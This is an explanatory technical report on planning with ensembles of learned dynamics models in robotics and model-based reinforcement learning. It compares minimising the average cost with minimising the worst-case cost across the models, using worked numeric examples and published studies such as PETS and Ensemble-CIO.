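# Planning with an ensemble of learned dynamics models: expected cost versus worst-case cost

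## Planning with several learned models, and two ways to score a plan

Planning with an ensemble of learned dynamics models is a method used in robotics and model-based reinforcement learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a controller first learns from data how its surroundings respond to actions, then uses that knowledge to choose actions. A single learned model always contains errors, and a planner that searches extensively enough tends to find plans that look good only because of those errors. One remedy is to learn several models from the same data and score every plan under all of them. The planner can then judge each plan by its average cost across the models or by its highest cost. Even with the same data and models, these two rules can lead to different actions.

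### States, actions and the cost of a plan

The vocabulary comes from optimal control. A state x_t is the list of numbers that describes the system at time step t; for a pendulum on a motor, the list holds the angle and the angular velocity. An action u_t is whatever the controller can set, here the motor's torque. A dynamics model is a function f that predicts the next state from the current state and action:

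x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)

Feed the first action into f, feed the predicted state back in with the second action, carry on to the end of the plan, and the resulting sequence of states is a rollout. A cost function c attaches a number to every step. For the pendulum it might be large when the rod hangs far from upright or when the motor works hard. The cost of a plan u = (u_1, …, u_H) over a horizon of H steps is the sum along its rollout:

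J(u) = c(x_1, u_1) + … + c(x_H, u_H)

Trajectory optimisation is the search for the plan with the lowest J. The planner cannot choose each action separately, because each one alters every later state. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The pendulum may have to swing away from the target first to build up energy.

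Engineers who know the physics can write f down. This report covers the case where they cannot, or would rather not, and instead fit f, usually a neural network, to recorded transitions. The standard method, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual next states, then plan with the fitted model as if it were the true dynamics.

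Executing a long plan without measuring the state along the way is risky even with a good model. Model predictive control (MPC) instead plans a whole action sequence, executes only the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Replanning lets the controller react to the model's latest errors, but it does not by itself make the controller robust. Lee gives a counterexample in which the state grows by a fixed factor at every step, and the planner looks one step ahead but puts no cost on the resulting state. The lowest-cost action is then always zero, so the state keeps growing however often the planner replans.

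### Two kinds of search

Differential dynamic programming (DDP) improves a guessed action sequence. It replaces the cost and the dynamics near that sequence's rollout with quadratic approximations. A backward pass then computes, from the last step to the first, the change of action that minimises the immediate cost plus the approximate cost of all later steps. This change has the form δu_t = d_t + G_t δx_t, where d_t is a fixed correction and G_t δx_t adjusts for the state's deviation from the old rollout. A forward pass tries the new actions on the full model. If the cost falls, the new rollout replaces the old one; otherwise, the algorithm shrinks the correction and tries again. A related method, iLQR, takes less computation because it uses only a linear approximation of the dynamics, and it is equivalent to DDP when the dynamics are linear. Both methods need derivatives, and both find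 a plan that is best only among similar plans. Lee points out that if the first guess leaves the pendulum hanging straight down with zero torque, the derivatives don't indicate whether to swing left or right.

Sampling methods don't need derivatives. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, computes a rollout and a cost for each, refits the Gaussian's mean and spread to the few with the lowest cost (the "elites"), and repeats. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives settings for a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place: 300 sequences per round, 30 elites and 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 rollouts per plan. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also draws random sequences around a current plan, but its new plan is a weighted average of all the samples. The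 weights are proportional to exp(−S/λ), where S is a sample's cost plus a correction for where the sampler was centred. The "temperature" λ sets how strongly the average favours samples with low S. A sequence whose S is higher than another's by λ gets about 37 per cent of the other's weight.

Planners that use neural networks tend to use sampling. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: gradient-based search typically fails to find satisfactory plans through a deep network, computing derivatives takes time that a robot may not have, and random samples are easy to evaluate in parallel.

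The search can also cause failures. Yin and colleagues tested three published models on three tasks, keeping the models, the cost function and the number of rollouts fixed and changing only how the cross-entropy method drew its samples. The original planner drew every action independently, while the new one drew one action and repeated it for as many actions as the model takes as input in a single step. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 74 of the original failures (55 per cent) were avoidable with those models. A bad plan may therefore be due to the search rather than the model. The model still contributed to some of the avoidable failures, though, because they include cases in which the search reached a region where the model's predictions were too optimistic.

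### Model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses a plan because a model wrongly predicts a low cost for it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary prediction, where an error often has no further effect. A planner searches for low predicted cost, so it tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates and avoid plans whose cost it overestimates.

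*Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that work from images, writes the predicted cost as the real cost plus a prediction error. The planner minimises this sum, so it may choose a plan because its real cost is low or because the model underestimates that cost. Suppose that all candidate plans have the same real cost, and that the model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among 10 plans, the lowest predicted cost will on average be about 1.5 below the real cost. The gap grows to about 2.5 with 100 plans and 3.2 with 1,000. In practice, candidates also differ in real cost, and sometimes the planner does need a larger search. *Search or Scoring?* distinguishes those cases from ones in which a larger search mostly lowers the predicted cost and not the real one.

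In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in H-JEPA, an existing planner that steers a simulated walking robot through a maze. H-JEPA adjusts the robot's actions in up to 90 gradient steps to lower the predicted cost. At 720 planning moments, they stopped the search at various points, executed the plan in the simulator from the same starting state, and compared the real distance from the target with the predicted one, both measured as squared distances in the model's internal feature space. The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

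In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also used the model to rank eight candidate plans at each of 300 states, then executed all eight. When the candidates were recorded action sequences, predicted and real rankings correlated at 0.41. When they were the winners of eight long gradient searches, the correlation was −0.03, and the model picked the best plan 12.0 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The model was therefore informative about ordinary plans but no better than chance at ranking the plans that the search produced. This happens because the predicted cost equals the real cost minus the model's "optimism", the amount by which it underestimates that cost. A step down the gradient of the predicted cost therefore combines a step down the gradient of the real cost with a step up the gradient of the optimism.

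*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives an example of exploitation in a task where a robot arm has to pick up a cube. One of the learned models predicted that grasps which missed the cube would still attach it to the arm. Better search cannot fix this error. Further training on the collected failed attempts raised success on the harder tests from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with that model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another.

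The problem is not significant in every task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and finds only small differences. It attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step, but acknowledges that models of other tasks may be less accurate. Horizon length matters because errors compound. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors at each step carry the rollout into states unlike anything in the training data, where the next errors are larger.

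Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, put the general problem as an inequality. In terms of cost it reads:

real cost ≤ predicted cost + C

The margin C grows with the horizon and with the largest mismatch between model and system in the region where the planner uses the model. Shortening the horizon reduces C but makes the planner short-sighted. The alternative is to keep plans out of regions where the model is inaccurate, which requires some indication of where those regions are.

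### Where the several models come from

An ensemble is a set of k dynamics models that all fit the training data. Where data are plentiful, they constrain the models to make roughly the same predictions, but the predictions differ where data are scarce. If one model's error makes a plan's predicted cost too low, the other models may therefore predict a high cost for the same plan.

The simplest way to get such a set of models is to train the same network k times from different random initial weights. Another way is to train each model on its own "bootstrap" sample, drawn with replacement from the full data set. When the data set is large, each sample leaves out about 37 per cent of the examples. PETS, a planner that *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) cites as a forerunner, combines a bootstrap ensemble with a sampling search.

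The third way needs only one training run. Morton, Witherden and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Deep Variational Koopman Models*, train a single probabilistic network that takes in a stretch of recent states and actions and returns a probability distribution over hidden variables. Those variables are meant to evolve linearly even when the system itself does not. Each draw from the distribution gives one sequence of hidden variables, and from that sequence a least-squares calculation recovers two matrices, A and B, which together make a complete linear dynamics model:

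z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t

Each of the thirty draws gives one model. The draws depend on the latest observations, so at every time step the controller makes a new ensemble, runs DDP on it and executes the first action.

Planning with an ensemble takes more computation because the planner must roll out every candidate plan under each model. A search that took 9,000 rollouts with one model takes 45,000 with five.

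The differences between the models measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, which more data would not remove. Vlastelica and colleagues built a small test world that contains both. An agent must cross a pool of lava by one of three bridges. The shortest is subject to random gusts of wind, which the agent cannot learn to predict. Another has no walls and is dangerous mainly to an agent that has not yet learned to predict its own movement.

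In a common design, one ensemble represents both kinds of uncertainty. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, with a mean and a covariance. Frauenknecht and colleagues explain that the covariance represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for disagreement, the average squared distance of the k predictions from their mean. Vlastelica and colleagues caution that the raw spread of simulated outcomes mixes the two kinds, so a planner that treats them differently has to compute them separately. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that disagreement is also only a proxy for error and can mislead.

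### The average and the maximum

Write J_i(u) for the cost of plan u under model i. If model i is itself probabilistic, J_i(u) is the mean over that model's own randomness, so that the index i carries only the epistemic part. The expected cost of the plan is the average over the ensemble:

expected cost = (1/k) Σ J_i(u)

The worst-case cost is the largest of the same k numbers:

worst-case cost = max_i J_i(u)

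Morton and colleagues describe both as objectives for their controller. In each case the planner looks for the u that minimizes the objective.

Both names slightly overstate what the formulas compute. The "expected" cost treats the k models as equally likely, which is a convention unless there is a reason for it. The "worst-case" cost is the highest cost under any of the k models. It does not cover models that nobody trained, or bad luck within a model, such as a gust of wind, because J_i already averages over that randomness. The maximum is taken over the costs of whole rollouts, each generated by one model, so the planner cannot switch to a different worst model at each step. For any plan, the worst-case cost is at least as high as the expected cost, and the two are equal only when every model assigns the plan the same cost.

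### An example with three models

Suppose the plan is a single number u, such as a steering correction, and the cost is the squared distance by which the vehicle misses its target. Two of three models predict that the vehicle needs no correction, and the third predicts that it needs a correction of 3. The costs under the three models are then u², u² and (u−3)².

| Plan u | Cost under models 1 and 2 | Cost under model 3 | Average | Worst |
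|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

A planner with only the first model would choose u = 0 and predict a cost of zero. If the vehicle behaves like the third model, the actual cost is 9.

The average cost is lowest at u = 1, where its slope, proportional to 2u + 2u + 2(u−3), is zero. The average there is 2. The planner chooses u = 1 even though the third model gives a cost of 4, because the other two models give only 1 each.

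The worst-case cost is lowest at u = 1.5, where every model gives a cost of 2.25. The third model gives the highest cost for smaller u, and the first two give the highest cost for larger u, so changing u in either direction raises the maximum. Compared with u = 1, the cost of this plan is 1.75 lower if the third model is right and 1.25 higher if the first two are.

Averaging the costs is different from averaging the predictions. The three models predict misses of u, u and u−3, and their mean is u−1. A planner that squared this mean prediction would also choose u = 1, but it would predict a cost of zero. The average cost is (u−1)² + 2, where the 2 is the variance of the three predictions, a measure of how much the models disagree. Leaving out the variance can change the choice when it differs between plans, but in this example it is the same for every plan.

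If we add a fourth model with cost (u−9)², the average cost is lowest at u = 3, the mean of 0, 0, 3 and 9, where the average is 13.5 and the worst case is 36. The worst-case cost is lowest at u = 4.5, halfway between the two extremes, where the average is 15.75 and the worst case is 20.25. The outlier has moved the average-cost choice by 2 and the worst-case choice by 3. Moving it one unit further out shifts the average-cost choice by a quarter of a unit and the worst-case choice by half a unit, so the difference widens. With k models in total, the average-cost choice shifts by only 1/k of a unit, while the worst-case choice still shifts by half a unit, however many sensible models the ensemble contains.

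Duplicates have the opposite effect. Adding a second copy of the third model to the original three moves the correction with the lowest average cost from 1 to 1.5, because 3 is now the best correction under half of the models. The correction with the lowest worst-case cost stays at 1.5, since a maximum doesn't depend on how many models attain it. Adding any model between the extremes to the original three also leaves the worst-case choice at 1.5, but it can change the average-cost choice. For example, a model with cost (u−2)² moves it to 1.25. If ten copies of the model whose best correction is 9 are added to the original three, the average-cost choice rises to about 7.2, while the worst-case choice is 4.5, the same as with one copy.

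## Minimising the expected cost over the ensemble

Computing the expected cost of a given plan takes only k rollouts and averaging their costs. Finding the plan with the lowest average is harder, because changing an action to lower the cost under one model may raise it under another.

### One long state vector for k linear models

Morton and colleagues search with DDP, which expects a single state and a single dynamics model. They meet that requirement by treating the whole ensemble as one larger system. Each of their sampled models i consists of two matrices, A_i and B_i, and an estimate z_{1,i} of the current hidden variables. The controller joins the hidden variables of all k models into one long vector, Z_t = (z_{t,1}, …, z_{t,k}). It places the A-matrices along the diagonal of a large matrix with zeros everywhere else, and stacks the B-matrices on top of one another:

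Z_{t+1} = diag(A_1, …, A_k) Z_t + (B_1; …; B_k) u_t

The zeros keep each model's state from influencing the others. All k models receive the same action u_t, so the search has to find one action sequence for all of them.

The cost depends on physical quantities, such as the pendulum's angle, but the models predict hidden variables. A decoder network translates these variables back into physical states, and its derivatives give the controller a quadratic approximation of the cost near each model's current rollout. The controller combines these k approximations into one for the average cost, and DDP then runs as it would for a single model. To keep the torque within the motor's limits, DDP searches over an unbounded number ũ and sets the torque to u_max tanh(ũ).

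In a one-step example with two models, both start at z = 1 and the cost is the square of the next state. One model predicts a next state of 1 + u and the other predicts 1 + 2u, so the stacked B is (1; 2). The best action is −1 under the first model and −0.5 under the second. The search picks u = −0.6, which gives the lowest average cost, 0.1. Averaging the two best actions would give −0.75 and an average cost of about 0.16. The search's choice is closer to the second model's best action because the action has twice as much effect in that model, so deviating from the best action by the same amount raises the cost more.

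In DDP's corrections, δu_t = d_t + G_t δZ_t, the matrix G_t now multiplies deviations in the states of all k models. A real pendulum has only one state, so G_t can't serve as its feedback controller. It only helps the forward pass compute the next candidate sequence.

### How the computation grows

The computation for the rollouts grows in proportion to k, but the computation for DDP on the stacked state grows faster. *Iterative Linear Quadratic Optimization for Nonlinear Control* (2022) gives the computation for a backward pass as on the order of H(n + p)³, where n is the length of the state vector and p is the length of the action vector. With k models of m hidden variables each, n is km. Morton and colleagues used four hidden variables in their prediction tests, and the pendulum has one action, so (n + p)³ is 125 for one model, 9,261 for five and about 1.8 million for thirty.

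That count is for full matrices. The A-matrix is mostly zeros, and skipping them makes the work proportional to k² rather than k³. Reducing it further with this method is hard. Because the models share an action, the best correction under one model depends on the states of the others, so the backward pass has to keep track of every pair of models.

Because MPC executes only the first action, the scenarios can share that action and differ in later ones. Tran, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026), in *Learning-enabled Acceleration of Scenario-based Model Predictive Control*, write the average-cost problem so that a single matrix determines whether the scenarios share every action or just the first. If they share just the first, each scenario becomes a separate planning problem after that step. With N scenarios, a naive solver then needs roughly N times the work of a single-scenario problem, according to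 Teuwen, Pas and colleagues (2026) in *FanCyqlone*. Their solver processes the scenarios in parallel and combines them in one small system of equations for the shared action.

If the models share the whole action sequence, the plan assumes that the controller will never find out which model is right. If they share only the first action, the plan assumes that the controller will know after one step, because every later action fits its own model perfectly. This can be much too optimistic. In the earlier example with three models, allowing the vehicle a second correction would make the predicted cost zero whatever the first correction was. Usually neither assumption holds, because a few steps of measurement rule out some models but not others.

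### PETS: particles and probabilistic networks

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) avoids derivatives and works with nonlinear networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) train five networks with Gaussian outputs on bootstrap samples of the data. To score a candidate action sequence, the planner creates 20 "particles", simulated copies of the system that all start from the current state. At every step, it samples each particle's next state from the Gaussian of one network. It then adds up the cost along each particle's path and averages the totals.

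The cross-entropy method then searches for the sequence with the lowest average cost. After each trial on the system, PETS retrains the networks on all the data so far. The method requires a lot of computation. In one test of the search itself, Chua and colleagues used 2,500 candidate sequences per decision, which would mean 50,000 rollouts with 20 particles per sequence.

Chua and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which network predicts each particle's next state. Under TS∞, a particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout, while under TS1 it redraws its network at every step.

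TS∞ assumes that the system follows one fixed but unknown set of dynamics. If the planner divides the particles equally among the networks, their average cost estimates (1/k) Σ J_i(u), the expected cost defined earlier. TS1 treats the system as if its dynamics might change at each step. Disagreement between networks then acts like random noise, much of which cancels over a long rollout.

TS∞ and TS1 can give very different expected costs. Suppose two models disagree only about sideways drift, with one predicting 1 cm to the left per step and the other 1 cm to the right. After 25 steps under TS∞, half the particles are 25 cm to the left and half 25 cm to the right. Under TS1, each particle follows a random walk and typically ends about 5 cm from the centre. If the cost is the squared distance from the centre, the average at that step is 625 under TS∞ and 25 under TS1. For a robot with a constant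 but unknown drift, TS1 therefore underestimates the expected cost at that step by a factor of 25.

TS∞ also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The spread among particles that share a network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' average outcomes estimates epistemic uncertainty. A worst-case planner also needs particles grouped by network, because under TS1 no rollout belongs to a single model, so there are no per-model costs J_i to take the maximum over.

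Chua and colleagues tested combinations of models and rollout methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged "half-cheetah". Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles of ordinary networks came next, and a single ordinary network did worst. The rollout method made only a minor difference by comparison, even though one of the methods rolls out the mean prediction and ignores the spread. Much of the benefit of an ensemble on these tasks may therefore come from better predictions rather than from averaging the costs of different outcomes.

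There were exceptions. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to the actions in the cart task, the planner generally needed to propagate uncertainty to perform consistently. Particles also helped when the horizon was too long for the model's accuracy. They spread out over time, so the average cost of distant steps depends less and less on the chosen actions, and the search in effect ignores steps the model can't predict. A planner with a single deterministic rollout keeps optimising those steps, and its performance on the half-cheetah fell.

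Training does not control the variance that a probabilistic network outputs far from its data, which is a practical problem for any average of this kind. Chua and colleagues saw this variance collapse to zero or grow without limit, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values found on the training data.

### Averaging over physical parameters

When a robot's physics is mostly known, engineers can build an ensemble without neural networks by varying the uncertain quantities in one simulator. Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov (2015), in *Ensemble-CIO*, did this for the Darwin-OP, a small humanoid weighing under 3 kg. Plans that worked in their best simulation made the real robot fall or shuffle on the spot. They created ten versions of the simulator with different limb masses, centres of mass and contact points between the robot and the ground. Ten models can't cover so many parameters,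 so they chose the variations by judging which errors were likely and which would matter for control.

Mordatch and colleagues decided against a single fixed sequence of controls, because no one sequence was likely to make all ten versions of the robot walk. They also decided against a single path of body positions, which might be physically impossible for some versions. What the ten models share is a target position for each joint at each moment. The robot's motors act like damped springs that pull the joints towards these targets, so the same targets produce different forces and movements in different models. The optimiser starts with separate targets r_i for each model and minimises

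average cost + a penalty on the squared differences between each r_i and their mean

The penalty draws the targets together, and the robot then follows the mean. Planning took about 5 minutes for walking and up to 20 for getting up from the floor, so it had to be done in advance.

The test on the physical robot covered three tasks, with 20 trials for each combination of planning method and feedback. With ensemble plans and an extra feedback loop that adjusted the targets during the movement, the robot stayed upright in 90 per cent of trials walking forward, 95 per cent walking sideways and 80 per cent turning. The samples are small, and an experimenter judged the outcomes by eye. Staying upright is also a weak criterion, because plans made with the single best model often kept the robot standing too, even though it tended to get stuck.

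Averaging also made the robot walk more cautiously, though nobody had specified this. Under the single-model plan, the robot landed on its heel and swung its foot just above the floor. Under the ensemble plan, it landed with its foot flat, lifted it higher and took more, smaller steps. A low swing is efficient if the contact points are exactly where the model places them, but it has a high cost in any model where the foot catches the ground, which raises the average.

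Shirai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is Linear Feedback on Smoothed Dynamics Sufficient for Stabilizing Contact-Rich Plans?*, tried the stricter version that Mordatch and colleagues had rejected. Two robot arms move a cylinder whose radius is uncertain. Derivative-based search is hard here because moving an arm has no effect on the cylinder until they touch. The paper therefore uses "smoothed" dynamics, in which the arm exerts a slight force from a distance. Its multi-parameter method searches for one action sequence with the lowest average cost over radii of 13, 14 and 15 cm. The sequence must also respect limits on collisions and joint torques at every one of these radii.

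From 340 starting trajectories, the optimiser solved 82.8 per cent of problems with one radius but only 10.6 per cent with three. Shirai and colleagues attribute the drop to greater complexity, including poor numerical scaling. Some of the problems may also have had no single sequence that satisfied the constraints for all three radii.

The plans that the method did find were more robust. With the radius varied at random by up to 1 cm, the average final position error was 1.9 cm for three-radius plans and 3.4 cm for one-radius plans, and the average orientation error was 8.8 degrees and 19.7 degrees respectively. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the three-radius plans, though, because the problems that the harder optimisation could solve may have been easier to begin with.

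In both studies, feedback worked better on plans made for several models than on plans made for one. On the humanoid, the extra feedback loop helped the ensemble plans and hurt the single-model ones. On the cylinder, linear feedback increased position errors for both kinds of plan, by a factor of about six for the plan made with one radius and about three for the plan made with three radii. A feedback controller also relies on a model, and a plan that tolerates model errors also tolerates some of the controller's errors.

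### Why averaging reduces model exploitation

Averaging makes model exploitation rarer, because several models would have to underestimate the same plan's cost at once. In the earlier example, 1,000 plans have the same real cost, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the expected largest of n such errors as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000 this is 3.24, so a single model underestimates the chosen plan's cost by 3.24 on average.

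Averaging five models with independent errors divides the standard deviation by √5, and the chosen plan then looks only 1.45 too cheap. Models trained on the same data tend to make some of the same errors, however. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the variance of an average of k errors when each pair has correlation ρ, in a paper about panels of judges:

variance of the average = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

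With ρ = 0.5 and k = 5, the variance is 0.6, and the chosen plan's predicted cost is 2.5 too low. Five such models give the same variance as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), or about 1.7, independent ones. Using thirty models reduces the underestimate only to 2.3, and adding more can't reduce it much further because the variance can't fall below ρ. Returns also diminish in practice. On the pendulum of Morton and colleagues, going from one model to five cut the average cost by 23 per cent, and going from five to thirty cut it by another 5 per cent.

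In this calculation every plan has the same real cost, so a misleading prediction does no harm except to cause disappointment. If the real costs also vary between plans, with a standard deviation of 1, errors lead to worse choices:

| How the planner scores plans | Chosen plan looks too cheap by (equal real costs) | Chosen plan's real cost is below average by (varying real costs) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.24 | 2.29 |
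| Average of five, correlation 0.5 | 2.51 | 2.56 |
| Average of five, independent | 1.45 | 2.96 |
| Perfect model | 0 | 3.24 |

A planner that relies on one learned model performs worse than it would with a perfect model. Averaging over five models recovers about 70 per cent of that loss if their errors are independent, but less than 30 per cent if the errors are correlated.

Scoring each plan by the maximum of five independent predictions underestimates the chosen plan's cost by about 0.75, compared with 1.45 for the average, mostly because the maximum adds a constant shift. The largest of five errors averages 1.16, so the maximum overestimates even a typical plan's cost by that much. The search then lowers the score by 1.91, compared with 1.45 for the average, because the maximum varies more from plan to plan. When all the errors are independent and of the same size, the maximum gives a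 more cautious prediction but a noisier ranking.

Real searches can encounter more or fewer large errors than this calculation suggests. Neighbouring plans share most of their errors, so 1,000 similar sequences offer fewer chances for a large error than 1,000 independent ones. But a search that refines its best candidates moves towards errors more effectively than random draws do. PETS also adds sampling noise, because it estimates the average roughly, from only 20 particles.

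Averaging never fully removes the bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the option with the best estimate leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result for a decision that minimises an average over a sample, and the argument also applies to sampled models. If a plan is fixed before the models are sampled, its average cost over the sample is an unbiased estimate. But the planner picks its plan after seeing the sample, and the lowest average cost it finds is never higher than the fixed plan's, so it tends to be too low.

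### A rare disaster in the average

Averaging limits the effect of one model underestimating a cost, but it also limits the effect of one model predicting a danger that the others miss. If a single model out of k predicts an extra cost D, the average rises by only D/k. Suppose a fast route costs 10 under 29 models and 300 under the thirtieth, which predicts that the robot will fall down a staircase. The route's average cost is about 19.7, so the planner prefers it to a slow route that costs 20 under all thirty models. With an ensemble of five, one of which predicted the fall, the fast route would average 68 and the planner would reject it.

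If one in thirty is a fair estimate of the probability of a fall, and a cost of 300 reflects how bad the fall would be, then the fast route is the right choice for anyone who cares only about the average cost. Both conditions are hard to meet, because weighting the models equally is a convention, and designers often set costs to make the search work well rather than to measure harm.

If a gust of wind causes a fall in about one run in thirty, the lower cost of the other runs can offset the fall. Disagreement between models doesn't average out over repeated runs. If the thirtieth model's prediction for the staircase is correct, the robot falls every time it takes that route, at least until new data change the models. Replanning helps only if the early steps reveal the danger while the robot can still turn back.

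## Minimising the cost under the worst model

In the staircase example, the worst-case rule picks the slow route because one of the thirty models gives the fast route a cost of 300. Scoring two routes this way takes the same rollouts as averaging. Searching among many possible plans is harder because the model with the highest cost changes with the plan, which puts kinks in the worst-case cost. In the earlier example, where the models' costs are u², u² and (u−3)², the worst-case cost has its minimum at u = 1.5, where its slope jumps from −3 to 3. A search for a point with zero slope won't find this minimum.

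### Planning against the current worst model

In the procedure Morton and colleagues use, the planner rolls out its current action sequence under all k models, finds the model that predicts the highest cost, and updates the sequence with DDP as if that model were the only one. It then finds the worst model for the new sequence and repeats the update until convergence.

Each round needs only k rollouts and a DDP update for one model, so with a large ensemble the procedure could run many rounds before using as much computation as the stacked search.

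Morton and colleagues give no argument that the procedure converges, and in the three-model example it doesn't. At u = 0, the worst model is model 3, with a cost of 9. Because the cost is quadratic, a single DDP update moves to that model's best plan, u = 3. Models 1 and 2 now give a cost of 9, so the next update returns to u = 0. The plan alternates between 0 and 3 for as long as the search runs. DDP's usual safeguard doesn't prevent this, because it only checks that the cost fell under the model in use, and that cost fell from 9 to 0. Keeping the best plan found so far doesn't help either, because both plans have a worst-case cost of 9. Even the averaging planner's choice, u = 1, has a lower worst-case cost of 4.

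The pendulum's costs aren't exactly quadratic, so the jumps may be milder. The procedure beat averaging on it with thirty models, but not with five or ten.

Smaller steps reduce the swings. Suppose that each round moves u downhill by a step size η times the slope of the current worst model's cost. With η fixed at 0.1, u ends up alternating between 1.33 and 1.67. If η is instead 0.2 in the first round, 0.2/2 in the second, 0.2/3 in the third and so on, u goes from 0 to 1.2, 1.56, 1.35, 1.52, 1.40 and 1.50, and the swings keep shrinking. The step sizes have to approach zero, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, or the search could stop before it reaches the minimum. This method is reliable when the costs are convex (bowl-shaped, so that the cost of a weighted average of two plans is never above the same weighted average of their costs). However, it is slow. The remaining error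 generally falls in proportion to 1/√N after N rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Another fix is to accept an update only if it lowers the worst-case cost, and to halve the step otherwise. This works in the example, because half of the jump from 0 to 3 lands on 1.5. With more than one action, however, the planner can get stuck. Suppose a plan consists of a speed s and a steering correction d, and that near the current plan the costs under two models are s + 10d and s − 10d. At d = 0 the two costs are equal. The steepest descent step for either cost mostly changes the steering, which raises the other cost by nearly as much. The planner therefore rejects both updates, however small the step, even though driving more slowly would lower both costs.

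There is one case in which the original procedure settles quickly and gives exactly the right answer. It occurs when a model is still the worst one at its own best plan, as might happen if one model has a much heavier pendulum than the others and predicts a higher cost whatever the motor does. Azhmyakov, Boltyanski and Poznyak (2008), in *On the Dynamic Programming Approach to Multi-Model Robust Optimal Control Problems*, prove the inequality that explains why:

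max_i min_u J_i(u) ≤ min_u max_i J_i(u)

The left side is the lowest cost the planner can achieve when it knows which model is right and that model is the hardest one. No single plan can have a worst-case cost below this value, so a plan whose worst-case cost equals it must be the best. In the three-model example, each model allows a plan with zero cost, so the left side is 0. No plan has zero cost under all three models, and the right side is 2.25.

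### Searches that handle several models at once

The kink disappears if the planner adds one more unknown, a bound t, and solves this problem:

minimise t, subject to J_i(u) ≤ t for every i

For any plan, the lowest t that satisfies all the inequalities is the plan's worst-case cost, so the solution is the same as before. But each J_i is smooth on its own, and a standard solver for problems with inequalities can handle ties between models for the highest cost. In the steering example, such a solver would find that lowering s reduces both costs. In the three-model example, it finds t = 2.25 at u = 1.5.

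A gradient-based solver needs a rollout and a set of derivatives from each of the k models in every iteration, as does a gradient-based search for the lowest average cost. The extra work is solving a small problem with k inequalities to determine the next step.

A second option is to round off the kinks with a "log-sum-exp" function:

S(u) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β J_i(u))

The exponentials make the highest cost dominate the sum. S is never below the worst-case cost, and it exceeds that cost by at most log(k)/β. In the example, the plan that minimises S is 1.15 when β is 0.1, 1.41 when β is 1 and 1.49 when β is 10. As β increases, the plan moves from close to the averaging planner's to close to the worst-case plan. But a large β makes the curve bend sharply near the kink, so quadratic approximations like those in DDP are accurate only over short steps. A planner can start with a small β and raise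 it as the search proceeds.

The slope of S is a weighted average of the models' slopes, with weights proportional to exp(β J_i). Each gradient step on S is therefore a step that lowers a weighted expected cost, in which the models that predict high costs count for more. The method of multiplicative weights uses the same idea but carries the weights over from round to round:

1. Start with equal weights on all the models.
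2. Find the plan with the lowest weighted average cost.
3. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η J_i), where J_i is the new plan's cost under that model, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Go back to step 2.

With η = 0.2, the example reaches u = 1.50 in four rounds. The first plan is u = 1, where model 3 gives a cost of 4 and the others give 1, so the weight on model 3 rises from 0.33 to 0.48. The next plans are 1.43, 1.49 and 1.50. With η = 1, the weights overshoot and the plans swing between values near 0 and values near 3, much as they do in the alternating procedure.

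If the costs are convex and η suits the number of rounds N, the average of all the plans so far has a worst-case cost that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant multiple of √(log k / N). The number of rounds needed for a given bound grows with log k, so going from five models to thirty only about doubles it. But each round is a complete expected-cost search, so ten rounds could take up to ten times as much computation as planning for expected cost alone. Starting each search from the previous plan reduces this.

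Sampling planners don't need any of these methods, because they don't use gradients. The cross-entropy method can roll out each candidate under all k models and score it by the highest cost instead of the mean. This takes no more rollouts than averaging, and it can take fewer. Once a candidate's cost under one model is too high for it to be one of the elites, the other models can't lower its score, so the planner can skip its remaining rollouts. This saves time only if the planner runs the models one after another.

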